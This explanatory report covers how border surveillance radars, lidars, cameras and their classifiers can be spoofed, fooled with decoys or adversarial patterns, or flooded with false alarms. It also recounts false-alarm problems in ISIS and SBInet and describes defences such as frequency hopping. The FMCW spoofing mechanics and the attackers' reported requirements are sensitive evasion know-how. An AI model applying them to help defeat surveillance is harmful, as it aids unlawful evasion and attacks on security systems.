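# Spoofing and adversarial manipulation of sensor-based border surveillance AI

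## What border sensors measure and how they can be deceived

Sensor-based border surveillance is the use of radars, cameras, lasers and radio receivers to detect people, vehicles and drones near a border. These sensors produce more readings than staff could watch, so border agencies use software to sort them first. The software discards what looks like wind or cattle, labels the rest and alerts an agent or the crew of a counter-drone weapon. Someone who wants to cross unnoticed or send a patrol to the wrong place can therefore target the sensors and software rather than the guards. Spoofing means sending a sensor a forged signal that it records as a genuine measurement. Adversarial manipulation is a broader term that also covers presenting real objects that pass for something else, and altering inputs so that a trained classifier (the software that labels sensor readings) gives the wrong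 answer.

Such systems are in daily use. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment*, a yearly review by the auditors of the US Congress, reported over 800 surveillance towers on US borders. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, the contractor GDIT, a unit of General Dynamics, unveiled a new model in 2026 with long-range cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light) and enough computing power to recognise images on the spot. The unveiling was a sales pitch, and Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego* mentions only cameras and radar on the General Dynamics towers already standing there. Other border systems do use lidar, however. Tyler (2022), in *The Increasing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Border Zones Prompts Privacy Questions*, listed it among the data sources for Lattice,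 the software that interprets tower data for US agents.

### One detection, from echo to patrol

Suppose a person walks down a dry riverbed at night, 3 km from a tower. The tower's radar sweeps the valley, and a little of its radio energy bounces off the walker and returns 20 microseconds after it left. The radar compares this echo with what the riverbed normally returns, detects that something is moving, and reports its distance, direction and speed, but can't yet identify it. The tower then turns a camera in that direction, and a classifier draws a box around the warm shape in the picture and adds a label and a confidence score. Tracking software links the box to the readings just before and after it to form a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and motion. If the track is labeled "person", the system alerts an agent, who looks at the picture and decides whether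 to send a patrol.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border* (2020) describes a sequence of radar, then the camera, then algorithms that pick out people and vehicles. Construction Dive, a trade news site, added that agents make the final determination of what the object is and whether it is a threat. Sometimes a ground sensor starts the sequence. In a slide that the border agency showed contractors, published in The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024), a ground sensor alerts a tower, whose software identifies and tracks the target before a human sees anything or can question the identification. U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) similarly defines "autonomous" as requiring a system that detects, identifies, classifies and tracks in real time and can adjust its own operation without active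 human involvement.

Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so a false reading at the start can reach the patrol, though it can also be filtered out before then. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a kind of review common in computer security). Their main criticism of the field is that fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system. The error has to persist through sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate, and then through the tracker.

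In one case Zhang and colleagues consider, an attacker forges a vehicle in a car's lidar data to make the car brake. A phantom (a reported target with no object behind it) less than 5 m ahead would trigger braking directly, but forging one that close remains difficult against modern sensors. A phantom farther away that moves steadily over many frames is more practical. The tracker registers it as an object, the prediction software extends its path into the car's own, and the car brakes. Zhang and colleagues class a forgery that works in fewer than 90% of frames as intermittent, but their rules allow the tracker to turn this intermittent error into a continuous one, because trackers are designed to bridge gaps. These rules are expert judgement and were not measured on a border tower, but the mechanism carries over easily to perimeter software, which raises an alarm when a track enters a marked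 zone. An attacker who can create a phantom outside the zone can trigger the alarm by moving it inside.

### What each sensor measures

A laser barrier is the simplest of these devices. An emitter sends a beam to a receiver, and the barrier raises an alarm when something interrupts the beam. The Border Security Force has put up such laser walls along parts of India's border. The receiver measures only whether enough light arrives, so it can't determine the distance or shape of whatever interrupted the beam. A goat or a bank of fog can set off the alarm just as a person can.

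Lidar measures distance. It fires a short laser pulse, waits for the reflection and multiplies the delay by the speed of light:

R = c × delay / 2

Here R is the range and c is about 300 million metres per second. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. One microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 m of range, and an error of a hundredth of a microsecond shifts the measured point by 1.5 m. The lidar fires in thousands of directions to build a cloud of 3D points, which software searches for the outline of a person or a vehicle.

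Ground radar uses the same formula with radio waves, but most modern sets work out the delay from a difference in frequency instead of timing a pulse. A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar transmits a signal whose frequency rises at a steady rate. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. If it rises by S hertz per second, the delay is the gap between the two frequencies divided by S, so R = c × gap / (2S). These radars can often resolve distance to better than a metre, and perimeter models reach from a few hundred metres to over 10 km. Motion towards or away from the radar also shifts the echo's frequency, which gives speed. Spinning rotors and swinging limbs add smaller shifts, called micro-Doppler, which help to tell a drone from a bird of the same size, as Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth and two colleagues explain in their account of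 Europe's planned "drone wall". Radar cannot tell one person from another, however, and leaves in the wind can look like many moving targets.

Cameras supply the detail that radar lacks. A visible-light camera records reflected light, so it works poorly in the dark. A thermal camera needs no light because it records the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off. Neither measures distance on its own, so a tower pairs them with radar.

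An RF drone detector is a passive receiver that recognises the radio signals between a drone and its operator and infers from them that a drone is present. Lee and colleagues describe Ukrainian and Russian drones that trail up to 20 km of optical fibre and use no radio. These drones emit no radio signal for an RF detector to receive, so they evade it without deception.

### Forged signals, decoys and altered inputs

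None of these sensors can identify the source of the energy that reaches it. Unlike a digitally signed message, an echo from a hillside carries nothing that verifies its origin. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) explains that a sensor converts a physical quantity into an electrical one, and that nothing can authenticate this conversion. The paper is about attacks through hardware imperfections, but the point also applies to an ordinary light detector, which produces the same current for equal light from any source.

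Deceptions come in three kinds, and they differ in where the falsehood enters.

An adversary can corrupt a sensor's input before measurement by supplying energy that imitates an echo. The sensor then reports an object that does not exist or places a real one in the wrong location. Such forgery is difficult, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on lidar security, lists precise aim, tight synchronisation with the victim's scan and continuous interaction among the requirements. For radio sensing, *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) names an accurate estimate of the victim's signal parameters and the ability to respond in real time. As a defence, a radar or lidar can vary its output unpredictably and reject echoes that do not match. Zhang and colleagues note that newer lidars include timing checks and coded pulses for this purpose.

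A decoy passes all of those checks because it is a real object, built or chosen to look like a different one, and it reflects the sensor's own energy from the right place at the right time. The error is in identifying the object. Another type of sensor may expose the decoy. For example, a metal-covered frame can return as much radar energy as a vehicle but has no engine heat. Movement may also reveal a decoy, since a balloon drifts with the wind and most drones do not.

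In an adversarial example attack, the sensor measures correctly but the classifier makes an error. The attacker alters the input, for example with a printed pattern on a jacket, so that the trained software misses a person whom any agent would recognise in the same picture. More precise timing or a better lens does not prevent this. A person checking the image may catch the error. A second classifier with different training may also catch it, because these attacks often depend on the particular model. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* lists that dependence among the attacks' limits, along with where the object has to be positioned.

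Decoys and adversarial examples can be hard to distinguish, because an attacker may shape a solid object specifically to mislead a lidar classifier. One test is whether a careful observer with the same data would also take the object for a vehicle. If so, it works as a decoy, but if only the trained model would make that mistake, it is an adversarial example, even though it is a physical object.

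### Phantoms, hidden targets and tired operators

*SoK*, a review of attacks on road vehicles, distinguishes attacks that make an object appear from attacks that make one disappear (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). Because people still answer the alarms in border systems, an adversary there may have a third aim, which is to wear those people out. Any method of deception can serve any of these aims, at least in principle.

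| | Create a phantom | Hide a target | Exhaust the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forged signal** | Laser pulses that a lidar records as an object | Pulses that mask the genuine reflections | Phantoms that return night after night |
| **Decoy** | A balloon that a radar reports as a drone | A drone whose shape and motion suggest a bird | Many cheap balloons at once |
| **Adversarial example** | A pattern that a classifier labels as a person | A pattern that suppresses the label | Patterns that fill the image with spurious boxes |

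The last column has a rough counterpart in research on cars, where Khan and colleagues describe attacks that add false tracking boxes until the car's software falls behind. At a border, the bottleneck is more often human. According to The Markup, US officials told contractors in 2024 that the system was missing too many crossings because agents spend long shifts in front of screens. Government Technology describes a single agent in front of nearly a dozen monitors. Defense One, citing several years of GAO reports, notes that staffing has also not kept up with the growth in sensors.

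A good perimeter radar should produce no more than about two false alarms a day, not counting those caused by animals. Even without an adversary, a control room that watches a hundred such radars would get up to about 200 a day, or one every seven minutes. An adversary who adds false alarms benefits even when agents dismiss each one correctly, because agents spend time on them and come to expect alarms to be false. Deliberate false alarms are also hard to tell from the ordinary ones that have troubled border sensors since the 1990s.

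Jamming differs from these deceptions in that it overwhelms the sensor with energy so that it cannot measure, and does not imitate a particular target. It can still hide a target. But a jammed lidar usually shows an abrupt change in point density, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* adds that the effect ends when the interference does. An operator may therefore notice that a sensor is jammed, whereas a well-spoofed sensor appears to work normally.

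Ordinary error also causes missed crossings and false alarms, with no adversary involved. Wind moves branches, fog scatters laser light and equipment breaks. According to internal Border Patrol memos cited by Government Technology, more than 30% of camera towers were out of operation in 2024, so a person could walk past one of those unseen without deceiving it. The alarm log alone is rarely enough to tell error from deception, because a phantom target and a windblown bush can leave the same entry. An investigator also needs the raw signal or the picture from another sensor.

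### From road vehicles to a fixed tower

Nearly all measurements of these deceptions come from research on road vehicles. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025, limiting the review to cars because other machines use different sensors in different surroundings. Most of the studies tested their attacks in simulation or on recorded data, and only some tested them physically. Forty-one manipulated the input to a sensor, while few targeted the fusion of several sensors. An earlier review of robotic vehicles, *SoK* (2022), found that almost all lidar spoofing work targeted outdoor autonomous vehicles, with ranges commonly up to 100 m. A success rate from such a test is good evidence that an attack works in principle, but a poor estimate of how often it would succeed against a tower that covers 10 km of desert.

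Distance favours an adversary who spoofs radar. A genuine echo depends on a signal that travels to the target and back, so it weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while a forged signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. If the target and the forger are both ten times farther away, the echo becomes 10,000 times weaker but the forgery only 100 times weaker. To spoof lidar from a distance, a forger has to hold a narrow beam on a small receiver. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* lists the victim's motion among the main reasons lidar spoofing is hard to sustain, and mounting the sensor on a fixed tower removes that obstacle.

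The defender's best advantage is that a tower looks at the same terrain for years, while a car constantly meets new streets. Each beam of a fixed lidar normally ends on the same rock or patch of ground, so software can learn the usual distance for that beam and detect departures from it. *Beam-Wise Statistical Background Subtraction for Static Roadside LiDAR* (2026) studies this method for traffic sensors. Radar can similarly compare new echoes with a stored map of echoes from the terrain. A phantom that appears to stand behind a known cliff is then plainly impossible. An adversary who wants to erase a walker from a lidar scan also has to fake the returns from the ground behind the walker, because missing returns would be suspicious.

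This advantage has limits. The same study notes that robust, reproducible methods remain scarce even for roads, and that the field lacks benchmark data for comparing them. It also deals with traffic, where nobody is trying to deceive the model. A phantom in open ground in front of the cliff would look as plausible as a real person, and a background model that updates itself will eventually treat anything that stands still as part of the background.

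Most published lidar and radar attacks assume detailed knowledge of the victim system, according to Khan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe radar attacks that start without such knowledge and estimate the signal by observing it. Because border towers stay in place, an adversary can do that for months, and can also watch which alarms bring a patrol and how long it takes to arrive. People who cross borders already learn from the towers without any electronics. A 2020 RAND study cited by Defense One found that border crossers went out of their way to avoid the towers.

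The defender also has some time, though only minutes. An agent who receives a doubtful alarm about a walker can look again, turn another camera, or wait to see whether the track moves as a person would before anyone drives out. Braking decisions in a car have to be made within a fraction of a second, and a crew facing an armed drone cannot wait minutes either.

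## False alarms in the first border sensor networks, 1997 to 2017

The US Border Patrol began burying seismic and magnetic sensors in the early 1970s, and they raised many false alarms from the start. The Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS), first funded in 1997, paired the sensors with cameras on tall poles. In 1999 the head of the immigration service told Congress that when a ground sensor went off, a camera would automatically turn towards it and the operator would immediately see the cause.

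*A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, found that the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS) had more than 11,000 sensors and 255 working camera sites but no automatic link between the two, after more than $429 million had been spent. The cameras could not detect movement, so they caught a crossing only if someone happened to be watching. When a sensor went off, a dispatcher had to choose a camera and steer it by hand, if one was nearby. At one site, a single dispatcher handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, with three keyboards for steering them. The Border Patrol had tried out an automatic link, but the camera did not always turn to the right sensor. The link also failed when several sensors near one camera went off in quick succession, so ordinary activity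 could overload it.

### What the inspectors counted in 2005

The inspectors took every entry in the Border Patrol's dispatch log for six sectors over five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005. Sensors had generated 31,787 of the 32,741 entries.

| Sensor alerts in the sample | Three southwestern sectors | Three northern sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 29,710 | 2,077 |
| Alerts that led to an apprehension | 252 | 5 |
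| People detected but not caught | 3% | under 1% |
| Identified false alarms | 34% | 92% |
| Cause never established | 62% | 7% |

The inspectors' best-known finding, that at least 90% of alerts were false, covers only alerts with an established cause. In the southwest, the Border Patrol established a cause for just 38% of alerts. Of these, 90% came from things like local traffic, trains and animals, which an agent had to go and check, and 2% came from faults, repairs or weather. Another 2% led to arrests, and the remaining 6% came from people who turned back, got away or waited just inside the border.

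Secondary accounts sometimes omit that qualification. IDSA's *Comprehensive Integrated Border Management System*, a 2017 brief from an Indian defence think tank, gives 2% as the share of all sensor alerts on the Mexican border that ended in apprehension. The true share was 0.8%, or 252 of 29,710 alerts.

The unexplained 62% of alerts matter more to anyone worried about deception. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, these alerts went unexplained because the dispatcher could not pass them on in time, no agent was free, or the agent arrived too late. Each southwestern sector was receiving an alert about every 44 seconds. The inspectors thought that only a small percentage of the 18,000 unexplained alerts were crossings, but even 8%, the share among the explained alerts, would mean that about 1,500 alerts in five days came from border crossers whom no agent found. This estimate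 is rough because one group can set off a string of sensors, and because a person is more likely than a herd of cattle to have gone by the time a late agent arrives.

The log was poorly kept. One sector marked 10,252 sensor alerts "Unidentified" and three "Not Available", while another marked 7,503 "Not Available" and none "Unidentified". No sector official reported analysing how accurate the alerts were, although several staff told the inspectors that ISIS spared agents from answering false alarms. The log had result codes for animals, trains and weather, but none for deliberately triggered alarms. In 2005, such an alarm would probably have ended up among the thousands of unidentified entries.

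Camera sightings led to apprehensions much more often, in 57% of the 155 cases in the southwestern sample. The inspectors pointed out that this comparison favors cameras, because dispatchers created a camera entry only after seeing something suspicious, while sensors created one whenever the ground shook enough. Still, the difference suggests that looking at the scene before anyone drives out is very useful.

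### Project 28 and SBInet

DHS absorbed ISIS into a larger programme, America's Shield Initiative. By February 2006 it had stopped work on that programme and moved the resources to the Secure Border Initiative, according to GAO's *Border Security* (2006). SBInet was the surveillance part of the new initiative. Like today's systems, it put radar and cameras on towers, but it relied on operators to identify what the radar detected. Software would show everything on one map in command centres and patrol vehicles. The first plans covered the entire land border with Mexico, according to Nextgov's *After SBINet* (2011).

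Boeing won the contract in September 2006 and started with Project 28, a $20.6 million pilot of nine towers along 28 miles (45 km) of the Arizona border, due in June 2007. *Secure Border Initiative* (Stana, 2008), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that Boeing had chosen software made for police dispatch, which could not handle the radar and camera data. Radar readings took too long to reach the screens, and rain set off the radars so often that the system was unusable. Nobody had tested whether the parts worked together before installing them in the desert, because the fixed-price contract allowed only eight months for the whole job.

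Boeing worked on the faults for months, and DHS formally accepted Project 28 in February 2008, with testing under operating conditions still to come. Border Patrol agents told Stana's team that the system was better than their old equipment but not what they needed, and that Boeing had designed it with little input from them.

The full SBInet system had more time for testing, but the tests were often poor. GAO's *Secure Border Initiative*, a January 2010 audit, found that testers had departed from the written procedure in 72% of test cases. Some changes were trivial, such as an extra click in a dialog box. In other cases, testers rewrote the whole procedure, or crossed out the step that confirmed sensor detections and wrote by hand that they had not tested those sensors. The programme office complained to Boeing that changes seemed "designed to pass the test" rather than to qualify the system.

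An independent contractor reported that, in one of these changes, testers had shortened the radar's scan and limited it to a small, predetermined area, ignored everything else, and passed the test on that basis. A radar raises more false alarms the more ground it covers and the longer it runs, so a short test on a small area is a poor guide to how many it will raise in a week on a tower. False radar detections in bad weather also returned, and were among five defects serious enough for DHS to postpone installation in February 2009. From March 2008 to July 2009 the programme recorded 1,333 defects, and new ones generally appeared faster than engineers fixed the old ones.

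DHS responded partly by reducing the project's scope and lowering its requirements. A second audit under the same title, GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (May 2010), found that DHS had cut the first stage from 655 miles of border to 387 and would now accept a system that identified less than half of the items of interest crossing the border. The low threshold makes the system easier to accept, but it also means that an intruder who doesn't try to evade detection may have an even chance of crossing unidentified.

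Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, froze most of SBInet's funding in March 2010 and ended the programme on 14 January 2011. (IDSA wrongly gives the year as 2017.) The department concluded, in an assessment quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Napolitano Cancels the US $1 Billion SBInet Virtual Fence Project*, that SBInet did not meet standards for viability and cost-effectiveness and could not provide a single technological solution for the border. According to IDSA, the department also found many false alarms, blocked lines of sight and unreliable data links. The programme had cost nearly $1 billion for 53 miles of coverage, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Applauds DHS Decision to End SBInet Program* (2011).

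### Laser walls on the rivers of Jammu

India had a narrower gap to close. Its border with Pakistan is fenced except where it crosses rivers that flood and shift. Kiren Rijiju, a junior home minister, put these unfenced river stretches at about 146 km, or 6.3% of the border, in a written answer to parliament (Lok Sabha, *Infiltration from Across the Border*, 2014). The Border Security Force (BSF) patrolled them by boat and had developed its own laser barrier, called Farheen, for them. By December 2014 it had deployed these barriers along the border in Jammu, in the north.

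After militants attacked the air base at Pathankot in January 2016, members of parliament asked whether laser walls would completely eliminate the chance of a breach. In Rajya Sabha's *Laser walls along riverine stretches along India-Pakistan border* (2016), Rijiju called the walls one measure among several, without saying they would prevent every breach. He said the current design was working satisfactorily and dealt with all the shortcomings of earlier laser walls. This official claim is weak evidence of how well the barriers worked, because he gave no detection probability or false-alarm rate and did not explain what the shortcomings had been.

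The BSF was more critical of its surveillance equipment as a whole. An internal review, reported by IDSA, found that the equipment failed in bad weather, left significant gaps at rivers and streams, took too many people to run and gave commanders no common picture. The proposed remedy was the Comprehensive Integrated Border Management System, which would feed lasers, radars, cameras and other sensors into one command centre. The home ministry approved two pilots in January 2016, both on stretches of the Jammu border crossed by many streams and covered in tall elephant grass. This terrain is difficult for laser barriers because swaying grass can break the beam.

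The BSF's tender described the force's needs and left bidders to design the solution, which IDSA takes as a sign that the force lacked the expertise to write a specification. IDSA also cites press reports that two attempts at testing had stalled, and an allegation that the BSF waived half the marks for critical requirements to let in cheaper bids. It compares the tender with SBInet, for which DHS had also asked contractors to propose their own approach, and had set no performance measures. IDSA does not say outright that the Indian tender lacked such measures. But a buyer that lets the bidder choose the solution needs a fixed standard to judge it by, such as how many crossings it must catch and how many false alarms it may raise.

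According to IDSA, the US border agency did better on the first half of that standard in its next programme, which required a sensor that could detect a single walking adult of average size at up to 7.5 miles (12 km). But this requirement is incomplete without a limit on false alarms, because a sensor that alarms constantly would also meet it.

### Why false alarms are a weakness even without an adversary

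These programmes failed through error and poor design, and there is no proof that anyone spoofed ISIS, Project 28, SBInet or the Indian laser walls. The sensors reacted to trains and rain because their designers had given them no good way to distinguish these from people, and weak testing and vague contracts allowed systems with such faults to be deployed. But a system that raises too many false alarms without any interference is already insecure, and an adversary can make it worse with little effort.

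Suppose a stretch of border produces 10,000 motion events a day, of which 10 are people crossing. The rest are animals, local traffic and wind. The system detects 95% of the crossings and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other events.

Real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 9%

Both error rates are low, yet more than nine alarms in ten are false because harmless events outnumber crossings by about a thousand to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Detecting 100% of crossings would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. The example is invented, but its result is close to that of the southwestern ISIS sample, where 8% of explained alerts came from crossings.

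Now suppose an adversary triggers 200 more alarms a day. The share of alarms caused by real crossings falls to 9.5 out of about 310, or 3%. If the agents on duty have time to check only 110 alarms a day, which used to be all of them, they can now check about a third. If they can't tell which alarms to check first, they will reach three or four of the day's ten crossings instead of nine or ten. This is called alarm flooding, and it lowers the number of people caught even though the sensors still detect 95% of crossings.

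If the agents notice that all 200 alarms come from one place, they can ignore alarms from there, but then they are no longer watching it. Similarly, ISIS staff generally did not investigate when many sensors in an area went off at about the same time and an earthquake, blasting or a storm could explain it. Staff could also reduce a sensor's sensitivity to filter out false alerts, but a less sensitive sensor also misses more people.

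Flooding may also change how operators treat the alarms they have time to answer. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task and interrupted them with alarms of differing reliability. About 90% of the volunteers answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, and most of the others answered either all or none. An agent in the example who behaved like the 90% would respond to about one alarm in eleven before the flood and one in 33 after it. This is a large extrapolation from a laboratory result, since a border agent has orders to respond and may face consequences for ignoring a real crossing.

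Evidence from working control rooms is more reassuring. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied warnings of possible mid-air conflicts at US control centres. Nearly half of the warnings were false, but they found no sign that controllers at centres with more false warnings responded less often or more slowly to true ones. Controllers watch the traffic themselves and had often spotted the conflict before the warning came. A border agent with a working camera on the right spot can likewise check each alarm against the picture. But the ISIS dispatcher with 32 cameras and three keyboards usually had only the alarm, and most of the border had no camera.

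## Radar and low-cost false echoes since 2014

Rain and cattle set off the early border sensors by accident, but armed forces have created false radar targets on purpose since the Second World War, when bombers dropped clouds of foil strips to fill enemy screens with echoes. Foil counts as a decoy because its echoes are real. Engineers later built devices that receive a radar's signal, alter it and send it back, so that the radar shows a target in empty air. Military writers often call this deceptive jamming, but this report treats it as spoofing. *Photonic chip-based Reconfigurable Radar Compound Jamming Signal Generator* (2025) describes an optical chip that copies an intercepted radar signal to several nearby frequencies at once, producing a symmetrical row of false targets.

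Such equipment used to be specialised and expensive. Software-defined radios changed that. They are general-purpose radios in which a program determines the signal, so a student can imitate a radar echo by writing code. In his master's thesis at Utah State University, *A Platform for False Data Injection in Frequency Modulated Continuous Wave Radar*, Chauhan (2014) did this against a radar modelled on those in cars and also built from software-defined radios. He could make an object appear closer by a chosen distance, with a very high probability of success. Commercial car radars work at much higher frequencies and are harder to attack. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, cite Chauhan for two of the reasons: the attacker's device must match the radar's starting frequency and keep its own transmissions from drowning out what it receives.

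### Why a radar accepts a forged echo

These are FMCW radars, which find range from the gap between the outgoing and returning frequencies during each upward sweep. Mixing the two signals leaves a tone at that difference, called the beat frequency. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a survey of attacks on radio sensing, give the range formula in terms of this tone:

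beat frequency = 2 × range × sweep slope / c

Take a radar that sweeps through 150 MHz in one millisecond, a slope of 150 billion hertz per second. For a walker 3 km away, the beat frequency is

2 × 3,000 × 150,000,000,000 / 300,000,000 = 3,000,000 Hz, or 3 MHz.

A second walker at 3.3 km adds a tone at 3.3 MHz. The radar separates the tones with a Fourier transform, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency, and treats each clear peak as a possible target.

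The relation gives a true range only if the signal travelled to an object and back, which the tone alone cannot confirm. If a transmitter in the valley sends a sweep with the same slope, and it arrives 22 microseconds after the radar began its own, the beat frequency is again 3.3 MHz. A radar that checks only delay and frequency will report an object at 3.3 km, because a real object there would have produced the same tone.

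Speed offers one further check. Between one sweep and the next a target moves too little to change the beat frequency noticeably, but the phase of the tone (its position within a cycle) does shift:

speed = wavelength × phase change / (4π × time between sweeps)

If the example radar works at 10 GHz, its wavelength is 3 cm. A person walking towards it at 1.4 m per second moves 1.4 mm between sweeps, which shifts the phase of the echo by about 34 degrees. A forger who alters only the delay can therefore create a phantom that gets closer every second but has a measured speed of zero. Simple software can reject such a target.

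### What the attackers had to know

The first cheap attacks would have failed that check. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) describes one in which a hobbyist's microcontroller board, wired to the radar, falsified the distance but not the speed. A more ambitious attack, in *Who is in Control?* (2020), added false obstacles and displaced real ones in field experiments with a self-driving test vehicle. It needed attacking radars on both sides of the road and, according to Komissarov and Wool, produced false speeds only by changing the distance from one moment to the next.

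Komissarov and Wool removed the inconsistency by forging distance and speed together. In one scenario, the victim radar registered a car ahead braking hard. The distance fell from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds, and the speed changed at a steady 10 m/s², as it would in a real emergency stop. In the other, a car that was keeping a constant distance seemed to accelerate away. They ran each scenario 15 times, and the measured speeds closely matched the intended ones.

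The attacker had to know the radar's sweep parameters and the victim's true distance and speed. Cables connected the attacking radio to a second software-defined radio that acted as the victim, so no signal crossed open air. Both radios operated at about 1 GHz, whereas car radars use 76 to 81 GHz, and the true relative speed was always zero. The victim's narrow sweep limited its range resolution to about 5 m, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a radar with finer resolution would have detected flaws in the false echo.

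In 2022, Ordean and Garcia carried out the attack over the air instead of through a cable, using two identical 77 GHz radars of a type that engineers use to calibrate driver-assistance systems. They wrote that nobody had yet spoofed radars in a "real-world, unrestricted environment", which seems inconsistent with the vehicle experiments of 2020 and overstates how realistic their own set-up was. The radars faced each other 4 m apart, with the victim's view limited to 6 m. The attacker did not have to synchronise with the victim, but it did have to know the starting frequency, bandwidth and duration of the sweep. It produced several phantoms, which moved towards the victim at about 1.6 cm per second. (The paper converts this to 0.5 km/h, but the correct figure is about 0.06 km/h.) The paper reports no phantoms moving at walking pace, which would be a harder test.

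Ordean and Garcia also hid real objects in the same experiment. A radar normally decides whether a peak is a target by comparing it with the noise at neighbouring ranges, which keeps the false-alarm rate steady when the background changes. Their attacker raised that noise slightly, which raised the detection threshold enough that most real objects fell below it while the stronger phantoms stayed above it. One of the two detection methods they tried still found a metal corner reflector, an ideal radar target. They had set the other to a false-alarm probability of 0.39 for each range cell, which would produce more false alarms than a border control room could handle. A stricter detector would make weak real targets easier to hide, though it would also make phantoms somewhat harder to create.

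Knowing the sweep in advance is a strong assumption, and later work dropped it. In *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, Graff and Humphreys (2023) simulated a forger who knows only that the target is an FMCW radar whose pattern repeats. Radars send sweeps in groups called frames, typically of tens or hundreds. The simulated forger listened to successive frames from 50 m away to work out the slope, timing and starting frequency of each sweep, and after about a dozen frames of refinement could follow the radar closely. Graff and Humphreys did not simulate the spoofing itself, and they used no real radar.

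MadRadar, a prototype by David Hunt of Duke University and colleagues, estimates a radar's configuration and attacks it in real time. It can add false detections and remove or shift real ones. *MadRadar* (2026), an abstract dated March 2026, notes that all but one of the earlier attacks had assumed the attacker knew the radar's configuration while it was running. In one set of trials, the attacker and victim were 15 m apart while a car drove away at about 9 m per second. *Jamming Case Studies*, the team's account of these trials, says the attack targets radars with a constant sweep slope, sweep period and frame rate, and calls randomising such parameters one of the easiest defences.

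None of this work shows how well a forger would spoof a ground radar from several kilometres away. A forged signal weakens less with distance than an echo does, but the forger still needs a clear line of sight to the radar.

### Changing frequency at random

A radar can make its next signal hard to predict by hopping at random between frequency channels. If it picks a new channel for every frame, a forger who transmits on the wrong channel produces no usable tone, because the frequency difference falls outside the band the radar processes.

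Suppose there are eight equally likely channels and the forger has to guess. The chance of matching one frame is 1/8, and the chance of matching three in a row is

1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/512.

This protects the radar only if its software waits for several frames before raising an alarm. A forger who guesses continuously against a radar with five frames a second will, on average, match three frames in a row about every two minutes. With a rule of six frames in a row, the average wait is almost 17 hours, but real intruders must also stay visible for longer before the radar raises an alarm. Allowing gaps weakens the rule. If the tracker accepts any three frames out of five, the forger's chance of success rises from 1 in 512 to about 1 in 62.

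The number of channels depends on how finely the radar measures distance. Resolution equals the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth of the sweep, so a sharper radar uses more of the available spectrum for every sweep. In the 4 GHz between 77 and 81 GHz, where most car radars work, the trade-off looks like this:

| Range resolution | Bandwidth of one sweep | Separate channels in 4 GHz | Chance of guessing three frames in a row |
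|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 150 MHz | 26 | 1 in 17,576 |
| 30 cm | 500 MHz | 8 | 1 in 512 |
| 10 cm | 1.5 GHz | 2 | 1 in 8 |

These odds apply only if the forger can use just one channel at a time and cannot react. A forger with enough equipment to transmit in all eight channels doesn't have to guess, and neither does one who hears the first sweep of a frame and retunes in time for the rest. Hopping before every sweep defeats the second forger, because the radar has already changed channel when the next sweep begins. The sequence must also be unpredictable, because anyone near a fixed tower can record it long enough to notice a repeating pattern.

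### Accidental interference is an easier opponent

Much of the evidence for hopping comes from a different problem, accidental interference between car radars, which is becoming more common as more cars carry radar. If two radars use different settings, the interference mostly adds noise and shortens their range, but if the settings are similar, one radar's sweep can register as an echo in the other and produce a phantom.

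Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, simulated dense highway traffic in which every vehicle carries an FMCW radar. They compared frequency hopping once per frame with hopping once per sweep, and also tested assigning frequencies by compass direction so that oncoming cars would use different ones. Hopping once per sweep worked best, but only with enough bandwidth. Assigning frequencies by direction added little, and they considered it not worth the complexity. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026) models the same problem on a highway, with each sweep starting at a random moment within its interval.

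These results are good evidence that hopping prevents accidental interference between radars. They are weak evidence about spoofing, because a spoofer could listen for the victim's next channel or transmit in several channels to be sure of a match, and another driver's radar does neither. Bazzi and colleagues call the interfering radar an "attacker" but state that the term does not imply intent. Such figures from a supplier therefore do not prove that its radar resists spoofing.

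### Shuffling the sweep itself

*BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020) applies randomness within a single sweep by cutting it into equal segments and sending them in random order. A real echo returns in the same order, so the difference between outgoing and incoming frequencies still depends only on the delay and stays constant from segment to segment. If a forger sends an ordinary sweep or guesses the wrong order, the difference jumps with every segment, which spreads the forged energy over many frequencies instead of concentrating it in one peak.

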